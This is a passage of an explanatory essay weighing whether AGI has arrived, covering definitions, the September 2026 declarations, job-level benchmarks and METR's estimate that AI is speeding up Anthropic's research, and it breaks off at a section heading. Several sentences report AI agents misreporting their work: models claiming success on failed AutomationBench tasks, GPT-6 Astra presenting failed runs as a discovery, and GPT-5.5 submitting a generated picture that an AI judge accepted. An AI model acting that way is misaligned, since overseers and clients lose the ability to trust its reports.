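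Chen and colleagues also answered a series of objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reprints some of the answers, along with replies from philosophers and other readers.

| Objection | Answer from Chen and colleagues | Difficulty with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Models act only when somebody gives them a task | An oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent | Many jobs involve noticing what needs doing |
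| Models have no bodies | Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech | Hawking still had a body and chose his own goals |
| Models make things up | People have false memories and biases too | An expert can often tell which of their own answers are doubtful |
| Models don't represent the world | Doing so only requires predicting what would happen if circumstances differed | Critics deny that correct predictions amount to understanding |

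The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the whole approach because he thinks behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. A big enough look-up table, listing a suitable reply to every possible message, could match a person's answers without any intelligence. Such a table is physically impossible, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table is impracticable but thinks the example still supports his conclusion.

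Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, that we already know language models produce their answers by statistical prediction, so we need not suppose that they understand anything. By the same reasoning, a complete theory of the brain would remove the need to suppose that people understand anything, unless we exempt people by definition.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call an objection prescriptive if it requires a system to work in a particular way as well as pass a test. An empirical objection is a prediction that systems built in a certain way will fail at something. Only empirical objections are relevant to when AI will be able to do people's work.

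### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or spiritual concept.

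Brockman thought that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI, according to an interview summarised in Chinese by 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*. He has also described AGI as a gradual process with no sudden moment of arrival, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI承认：为了AGI安全，推迟最新模型，赚钱也得让路*.

A few days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. According to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*, OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more to come. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that Huang had already declared AGI once in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents. His declaration is very weak evidence because he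 would benefit from the claim whether or not it was true.

Neither man gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted when it compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design.

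The society says nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence. The older proposals it lists include the Coffee Test (making coffee in an unfamiliar house), the Robot Student Test (earning a university degree) and the Employment Test (doing jobs that people are paid to do). None of these three appears in the society's summary of the evidence on Astra. Of the three, the Employment Test is the closest to Müller and Bostrom's definition, which concerns most human professions.

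The society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI announced a proof that would settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only helped formalise and check it.

Huxiu argues that the disagreement over Astra shows that AGI has not arrived, because an AI that had really crossed the threshold would end the dispute. That would be true if AI met every definition of AGI in one sudden jump. In a gradual transition, AI would meet easy definitions years before hard ones, so people using different definitions would announce AGI's arrival at different times. Serious claims that AGI has arrived have been spread over at least three years. This slightly favours a gradual transition, but AI could still meet the harder definitions in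 a single jump.

### Learning that lasts

People are usually much better at a job after a year than in their first week. Huxiu reports that Astra invented its own notation to keep track of unfamiliar environments but discarded it after each task, so nothing it had worked out helped with the next one.

David Duffy, a reader who replied on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that causes severe memory loss. Duffy doesn't think such memory loss means a person lacks general intelligence. That seems right, but a person who couldn't remember last week's work would struggle in most professions. A system could therefore have general intelligence in Chen and colleagues' sense and still fall short of human-level machine intelligence.

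Developers often make up for missing memory with written notes, but these can go out of date. Brockman said that OpenAI had spent much of 2026 writing "skills", instructions that showed its models the right way to do things inside the company. On balance they made Astra worse, because it could find better methods than those OpenAI had prescribed. This is a sign of greater general ability, but it also shows that written lessons can become a hindrance when the model changes.

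Researchers could measure lasting learning by giving two copies of a model the same job for six months. One copy would keep its notes and any updates from training, and the other would start afresh every morning. The gap in their performance would show how much the first had learned. If that gap kept growing about as fast as new human employees improved at the job, existing methods would be supplying the missing ability.

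If the gap stopped growing after a few weeks in several successive models, despite heavy investment, that would suggest a new method was needed. The evidence would be much stronger if a system that stored knowledge differently then kept improving for months. Testers should decide beforehand what counts as a different way of storing knowledge. Retraining a model every night by ordinary reinforcement learning should count as an extension of existing methods, since developers already use that procedure.

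### Learning from little data

Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to consume the whole internet. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put the training text of the 2023 models at hundreds of gigabytes. At about six bytes a word, 300 gigabytes is 50 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need more than 1,100 years to read that much.

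Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is a good answer for skills a model has already mastered, but it doesn't help with a new company's products or a rare trade, where there may not be enough examples to learn from. Elisa Freschi, another reader on Daily Nous, thinks the difference shows that babies recognise patterns while language models learn by sheer quantity.

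But for most jobs, the amount of data a trained model needs to learn one more task matters more than the amount needed to train a model from scratch. With in-context learning, a trained model often needs little data for a new task. A working adult who learns a new procedure also draws on decades of experience.

Testers could compare how quickly models and people learn new rules by inventing a tax code that no model could have seen in training and giving models and trainee accountants the same worked cases. They would record how many cases each needed to reach 90% accuracy. People might do less well than expected. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) cites a study in which expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a tax law that had replaced an older one.

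If each generation of models needed fewer cases until they needed no more than human trainees, extending existing systems would be enough. But if models still needed ten times as many after several generations of larger training runs, and the number fell only when developers changed how the models learned, that would be evidence that a new method was necessary.

### Originality

Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a much harder test, in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it discovered general relativity (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*).

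Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so a system might fail that test for lack of data, which would make the failure hard to interpret. Almost every physicist alive in 1910 would also have failed, so the test applies to Chen and colleagues' superhuman tier. A machine could do the work of most human professions without passing it.

The Navier–Stokes proof makes it hard to claim that AI can't find anything new. Mathematicians had been unable to solve the problem since the 1930s, and OpenAI announced that its models had solved it in 88 hours, according to *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026). But people had chosen the problem, and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thinks the main remaining gap is invention, including of new concepts and research programmes.

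Kilov doubts that human creativity is as special as it looks. On one theory, people generate many ideas without knowing which are good, then keep the few that work. Each attempt has roughly the same chance of success, *q*, so the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If one idea in a thousand works, 100 attempts succeed about 10% of the time and 3,000 attempts about 95% of the time. A run of discoveries can also be luck. Kilov imagines 10,000 people who each toss a coin 20 times, some of whom will get at least 15 heads. (The expected number is about 207, though Kilov puts it at ten.)

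If the theory is right, AI should become original first in fields where someone can check thousands of ideas quickly. Mathematics is such a field, because a computer can check a formal proof. In much of medicine or business, a single idea may take years to test, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence about originality in those fields.

In a better test, researchers would collect research questions from models and experts, hide who proposed each one and fund a random selection. After a few years, specialists would judge which questions had proved fruitful. If the models' success rate rose steadily towards the experts', existing methods would be producing this kind of originality too. If models kept getting better at solving other people's problems but their own questions remained poor, that would support Knoop's view. To show that a new method could provide the missing originality, a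 different kind of system would have to do much better.

### Understanding or a collection of skills

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that a system can gain many abilities without becoming intelligent. As Kilov explains their view, intelligence means doing "more with less", by applying a few compact ideas to many problems. Their main example is the inverse square law, which describes how gravity, electrostatic force and sound weaken with distance. They think language models are closer to "vast assemblages of diverse calculators", which do more only by adding parts.

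Kilov replies that human expertise is also largely a collection of separate skills. Neurologists do badly at diagnosing heart patients. Chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. In a classic experiment, people read about a general who split up an army so that small groups could converge on a fortress. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The story suggests the solution, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but only 3 of 15 people found it when nobody told them the story was relevant.

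Kilov concludes that a machine with millions of specialised skills would have general intelligence, even if nothing unified them. The evidence does show that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's standard would exclude a lot of ordinary human thinking. But in another version of the experiment, 76% of people reached a complete or partial solution once they knew the story was a hint. They could apply the idea to a new problem, even though they rarely noticed on their own that it applied. Separate medical and military skills alone would not have let them do that.

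A large enough collection of skills would meet the human-level standard for a fixed list of professions. Jobs change, however, so the system would also need to learn new skills with a reasonable amount of training. Developers could measure how much extra training a model needs for each new profession. If the fiftieth profession takes far less training than the fifth, the model is reusing what it learned before, as Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell require. If the training needed per profession stayed level through several generations of models, existing methods might still reach human level through large amounts of training, but they would keep falling behind whenever work changed. A new kind of system that learned later professions with much less training would show that the old methods had lacked something.

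A quicker check is to change a problem slightly. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes models that answer a question perfectly in one wording but struggle with it in another. If this gap shrinks with each new model, on new questions the models weren't specially trained for, they are learning something more general than memorised responses.

### Whether either side has moved the threshold

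Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes the usual case against critics. People treated chess as a sign of real thinking, but it seemed less important after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 and received little news coverage. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss an ability as mere mechanism once a machine has it, to keep humans special.

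Critics can have good reasons to drop a test. People expected a machine that played excellent chess to be intelligent in other ways, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig likewise discount law and medical exams because a model can pass them without the wider competence expected of a person who passes. It is fair to accuse a critic of moving the goalposts only if that critic set a standard, saw a machine meet it and then asked for more without showing that the test had failed to measure what it was meant to.

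A critic who names the tasks and the pass mark in advance can't easily move the threshold later. According to the AGI Society, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims that AGI is here, answered Huang in September 2026 by pointing to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had already proposed. They had specified that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

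The opposite charge has some force against Chen and colleagues. Their starting definition is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. But when critics say the system should also do tasks that involve a body, Chen and colleagues dismiss this requirement as biased towards humans. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that their own definition was based on humans. The charge is weaker against Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, because their emphasis on range is close to what some early AGI researchers meant by the term.

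OpenAI is the critics' best example. Its charter sets a demanding standard for AGI, based on performance at most economically valuable work. An October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. Huxiu reports that the companies have since replaced the AGI clause with a fixed term, so the agreement's duration no longer depends on such a declaration.

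Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an extremely vaguely defined term, according to Wu. Brockman then announced the AGI era without showing that Astra met the charter's standard. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work (EconoTimes, 2026). Astra's high scores on puzzles and mathematics can't substitute for a GDPval result, because the charter's standard is about the work people are paid to do.

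## Whether AI can do real jobs

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test. A machine passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and Nilsson measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The test suits the claim of a gradual transition because this fraction can take any value from zero to one. It should rise slowly enough to track if the transition is gradual, stay low and then jump if the transition is sudden, and stop partway if progress plateaus.

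Nobody has measured what fraction of human work AI can do. Counting the workers machines have already replaced would underestimate it, because adoption lags behind ability. The count would also miss tasks that AI can do within larger jobs that it can't, as Steve Newman explains in *Beyond the Turing Test*. Job interviews and professional exams are poor tests too, because a model can answer their short questions well without being able to do the job. Newman suggests trial projects that would take a skilled person hours or days. The right comparison is with people who do that work for a living, since they are usually better at it than the average person.

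Several recent tests resemble Newman's trial projects. All of them cover work done at a computer, so they provide little evidence about jobs like nursing or plumbing, which also count in Nilsson's fraction.

### Work that experts and clients judge

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test covering 44 mostly digital occupations, whose American workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared work by AI with work by a professional, without being told which was which.

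In the first results, the experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's own models had improved roughly linearly over time. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 matched the experts soon afterwards and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better.

A model could match experts on GDPval without matching them at their jobs, because each task comes with complete instructions and all the necessary files, and nobody has to consult a colleague or work out what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. The grading is also imprecise, since two experts judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time.

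The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete freelance commissions in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed it with the data company Scale AI. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and are together worth $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports. Human judges compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

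When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later results of 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The first figure published for Fable 5, in July 2026, was 16.1%, but it covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test. 新智元 notes that the rate would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the remaining projects.

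The sixfold increase since 2025 reflects improvements in both the models and the setup they worked in. The newer agents had more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two new models, because it costs more to run. Including these improvements is acceptable in a test of whether AI can do real jobs, since an employer would use the best setup available, but it makes the increase a poor measure of progress in the models alone.

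Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge. It ranked the models in almost the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom, and it submitted a realistic picture from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model to see that the picture isn't a rendering of it. Such automatic grading could show rapid progress that paying clients would not notice.

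### Work that a computer can check

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) avoids this problem by checking what an agent has done to a simulated company's records. Shepard and Salimans built it at Zapier, which makes software that connects business applications. The agent gets one instruction and works with the company's email, calendars, spreadsheets and customer records, but can't ask anyone for help.

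In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a user says that a €120,000 sale to Meridian Corp has closed. The agent must update the right record among three customers with similar names and convert the price at the newer of two exchange rates. It must also find the email that explains which team to notify, and spot an urgent complaint filed under Meridian's parent company. The grading program makes six checks, three of which confirm that no notice went to the wrong team. The agent must pass all six to pass the task.

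The best model in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. By late 2026, the best results ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in both marketing and operations. These results came from different models, and the average of the results, about 58%, is higher than any single model's overall score.

Scores started low partly because Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder wherever existing models found them easy. The models could already operate the software, and even small ones completed 80% to 100% of the tasks when given hints about where to look. Without hints, they stopped searching too soon or dealt with only some of the items on a list. The rapid rise in scores since then shows that developers can fix such faults within months, at least in simulated offices.

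*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of professions. The researchers asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and a program can compare the AI's finished work with the expert's. The researchers keep about 90% of the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. In the first results, the best combination of model and software passed fewer than half the tasks in the easiest group and under 10% in the hardest. Across all the combinations tested, the average pass rate in the hardest group was below 1%.

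Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports results on 122 public tasks from a later version of the exam. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first, passing 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each. GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%, but the AGI Society cites 59.3% from OpenAI, so the two results probably differ in their scoring or their tasks. The later version doesn't separate easy tasks from hard ones, so its results can't be compared directly with the first ones. Pass rates also leave out a lot of partial success. Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available marks while fully completing fewer than half the tasks.

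### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capability index. According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

In an October round that included the previous versions of both models, for example, Epoch chose 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help.

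Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would apply to its staff's work. A score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They add that Epoch would have rejected each of these pieces of work, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it.

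The leading models did best at programming and data analysis, where the instructions were clear. They had more trouble with judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, yet it produced a chart with far too much information, while a human designer made a simple one. The models could also suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

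The experiment is the most revealing of these failures. An editor can fix a missed formatting rule in a few minutes, but someone who doesn't already suspect the token limit (the cap on how much text a model may produce) might publish the experiment's false finding. Two drafts that each meet 65% of the requirements can therefore need very different amounts of human work, so Hong and colleagues warn against reading that score as 65% of the way to automation.

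Epoch's standard may be stricter than the one its employees meet on a first draft, since people usually get comments and a chance to revise. The trial would be more useful if each model could revise its work after one round of comments, and if the staff recorded how many minutes they spent commenting. The sample is also small and comes from one research organisation. But the trial has an advantage over larger tests, because the people judging the work would have had to use it.

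In February, AI failed every task that Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, gave it from his own job. Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch has partly automated that task and dropped it from the test. This is a small example of a gradual transition within one workplace. Dropping completed tasks makes the transition harder to measure, because the average score on the remaining tasks could stay at 65% for years while AI took over more and more of the work. Researchers should therefore keep a count of the tasks they remove.

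Fable 5.2 looks better in a test of whole working days. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that it completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour days, compared with 55.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Of the 18 models, 13 completed fewer than 20%. The best agents can evidently keep working through a long and changing list of duties, but Epoch's results suggest they are less dependable when the work requires taste or scientific judgment.

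### Why good work on each step can leave a job undone

Suppose a job has ten linked steps, and an agent does each one correctly 95% of the time. If it never corrects a mistake, and mistakes on different steps are independent, the chance that the whole job is right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

An agent that looks 95% reliable thus fails at two jobs in five. Longer jobs are much less forgiving:

| Reliability on each step | Ten steps all correct | Fifty steps all correct |
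|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

People make mistakes too, but they notice many of them. If the agent found and repaired half its errors, it would effectively be 97.5% reliable per step and would complete 78% of the ten-step jobs. If it repaired four fifths of them, it would complete 90%. Learning to check its work could help an agent as much as a large improvement in its basic skill.

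In early 2026, models were poor at reporting their own failures. When Claude Opus 4.7 failed an AutomationBench task, it reported success 72% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 91% of the time. An employer can plan around a worker who admits to being stuck, but if an agent wrongly reports success, someone has to check all of its work.

The same arithmetic can make steady progress look sudden. On a task with six independent checks, raising the pass rate for each check from 68% to 86% raises the chance of passing all six from 10% to 40%. That is about the difference on AutomationBench between the best model in April and GPT-6 Astra in September. A jump in completed jobs is therefore much better evidence of a sudden transition if partial scores also jump.

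Accumulated slips can't explain every failure. If they did, agents would succeed less often on freelance projects that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline. Agents can finish some programming projects in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Making each step more reliable won't help with a project that includes a step the agent can't do at all. If agents are missing skills like these, their progress could more easily plateau or jump.

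### What rise in success would favour each hypothesis

The Remote Labor Index is the most useful of these tests for following a trend, because it uses whole pieces of paid work and its scores started very low. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the odds of success rose about sevenfold, from one success for every 39 failures to one for every 5.3. If the odds kept rising at that pace, the success rate would reach about 58% by spring 2027 and about 91% around the end of that year. Even if each sevenfold rise took twice as long, the rate would pass 50% by autumn 2027. These projections are rough, because they rest on two data points and the agents' equipment improved between them.

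Freelance projects are not jobs, so to get closer to Nilsson's fraction, researchers could draw a random sample of computer-based jobs, giving more weight to those that employ more people. They would place an AI in each job for three months and ask the managers whether its work was acceptable for that position. They would repeat the trial every year with the same kinds of job and the same standard. The figures below are judgments about what each hypothesis should predict, and others might reasonably choose different ones.

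| Hypothesis | Freelance projects completed | Sampled jobs done acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual transition | Passes 50% by the end of 2027, after several models with results in between | Rises over several years, for example from 5% to 15%, 35% and 60% |
| Sudden transition | Stays below 25% for at least a year, then passes 80% within three months | Rises from below 5% to above 50% between one yearly trial and the next |
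| Plateau | Remains below 25% through 2028, despite better-funded attempts with several new generations of models | Changes little for three years and stays well below 50% |

A success rate still below 25% at the end of 2027 would count against a gradual transition at the present pace, but it would not show whether progress had stalled or was merely slow before a jump. Results in individual fields would help somewhat. If agents began to complete a few music or 3D projects, and then more with each new model, the missing skills would be arriving gradually even while the overall rate remained low.

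The results so far favour the gradual hypothesis over an immediate plateau. Success on freelance projects rose over several models to 15.8%, and Epoch has begun to hand over one kind of task to AI. The results are weaker evidence against a sudden transition, because the models still fall short of a professional standard on most of the freelance work and nearly all of Epoch's tasks, and a later system could still master much of that work at once.

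## AI systems speeding up AI research

Anyone who extends a trend in capability or completed work assumes that AI research will continue at roughly its recent pace. If AI systems take over more of that research, each model could help produce the next one sooner, and a gradual transition could become sudden without any new method. AI research acceleration is how much faster AI progresses because AI systems do part of the research. It is the most important measurement for distinguishing a gradual transition from one that turns sudden, because it could rise before the other trends change.

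### When progress feeds on itself

In the simplest model of this feedback, AI systems do all AI research on a fixed set of computers. Software quality is the amount of useful work those computers can do, so doubling it also doubles the research effort. Suppose that each doubling of all the effort spent so far yields *r* doublings of software quality. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but the AIs work twice as fast. The time needed is therefore multiplied at each step by

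2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take:

| *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Progress speeds up by itself when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. With an *r* of 2, each doubling would take so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into about 20 months, which is impossible in reality. Genewein and colleagues expect physical and practical limits to bend progress into an S-shaped curve long before then, but nobody knows where those limits begin for AI research.

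One likely limit is the computing power needed for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same computers would spend much of their time waiting for results. If doubling the AI workforce on fixed hardware raised research effort by only about 41%, or half a doubling, *r* would have to be above 2 for progress to speed up by itself, unless better software also reduced the computing power each experiment needed.

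Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. In the simple model, the first two links pass on every gain in full and *r* describes the third, but in a real company any of the three could be weak.

### Faster workers and faster progress

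A company whose engineers work twice as fast doesn't necessarily improve its models twice as fast. Suppose programming takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project then takes 64% of the original time, which makes it only about 1.6 times faster. If the team also has to wait for a training run, the gain is even smaller.

Even the productivity of individual workers is hard to measure. In a 2025 trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, METR randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without access to AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster. The models they used are long out of date, so the slowdown no longer describes current models, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust self-reports. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found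 that newer models did speed developers up, but the trial's design had become unreliable because many developers were unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI.

Researchers have since relied more on surveys. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can rise more than value because, as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out, people also use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Asked the same question about each date, respondents estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025 and a twofold gain for March 2026, and forecast a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027. The rise in these estimates is more informative than their level, since people who overrate AI's help by the same proportion every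 year would still get the direction right.

Counts of output can also overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents alone more than double how much an individual Anthropic researcher gets done.

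When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it gave the company's staff survey little weight because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the wording may have influenced the replies. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast a company's models are improving and then ask why. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its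 models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage of the assessment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes.

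METR measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, so one year brought almost two years of progress at the old rate. Several other figures show how uncertain this is:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
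| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. If the earlier scores were too low, the comparison exaggerates Anthropic's speed-up.

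METR also considered other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show whether models are also improving faster at the kind of judgment that Epoch found lacking in its trial.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. It adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The assessment is therefore stronger evidence than a company's claim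 about itself, but weaker than a result other researchers can reproduce.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Models can improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI's help, such as a better training method or more staff. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up in late 2025, but thinks other non-AI factors probably contributed. It currently guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the increase over the old pace, and calls that estimate substantially uncertain.

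Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude from these figures that AI has raised the pace of progress 1.7-fold. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 1.9 and the excess is 0.9. AI is responsible for 80% of the excess, so its effect is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Multiplying 1.9 by 0.8, which gives 1.52, would wrongly attribute a fifth of the old pace to the other causes of the speed-up.

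The result depends on two uncertain numbers. The next table varies both, with 50% as an illustrative lower share for AI.

| Overall pace | AI's effect if it causes 80% of the excess | AI's effect if it causes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.8 | 2.44 | 1.90 |

The calculation also combines an average since October 2025 (1.9) with a figure for the present (80%). If AI's contribution grew during the year, its current effect could be larger than 1.7.

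A 1.7-fold effect on progress is much more than a 1.7-fold gain in productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubled pace to the increase in labour needed to produce it. (Although Cotra works at METR, she took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.)

Software is only one source of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, and the efficiency of the software at least threefold. Together they make AI training about 12 times as powerful each year. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be 144-fold (12 × 12). If computation still grew only fourfold, software would have to improve 36-fold a year instead of threefold, which means 3.3 times as many doublings. Cotra estimates this factor at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range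 to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the overall speed-up and AI's share of it.

The next step is that labour is only one input to better software. Cotra assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally, so that

research output = √(labour × computation for experiments)

If computation keeps growing at its earlier rate, getting two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. That would be like every researcher doing ten days of work each day.

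Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold from their internal models. This roughly agrees with Cotra's tenfold, but it is not strong confirmation, since self-reports have been badly wrong before and the calculation depends heavily on the equal weights. Making software research 2.5 times as fast would take only 3.7 times the labour if labour had 70% of the weight, but 21 times if it had 30%.

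### Anthropic's threshold and Cotra's extrapolation
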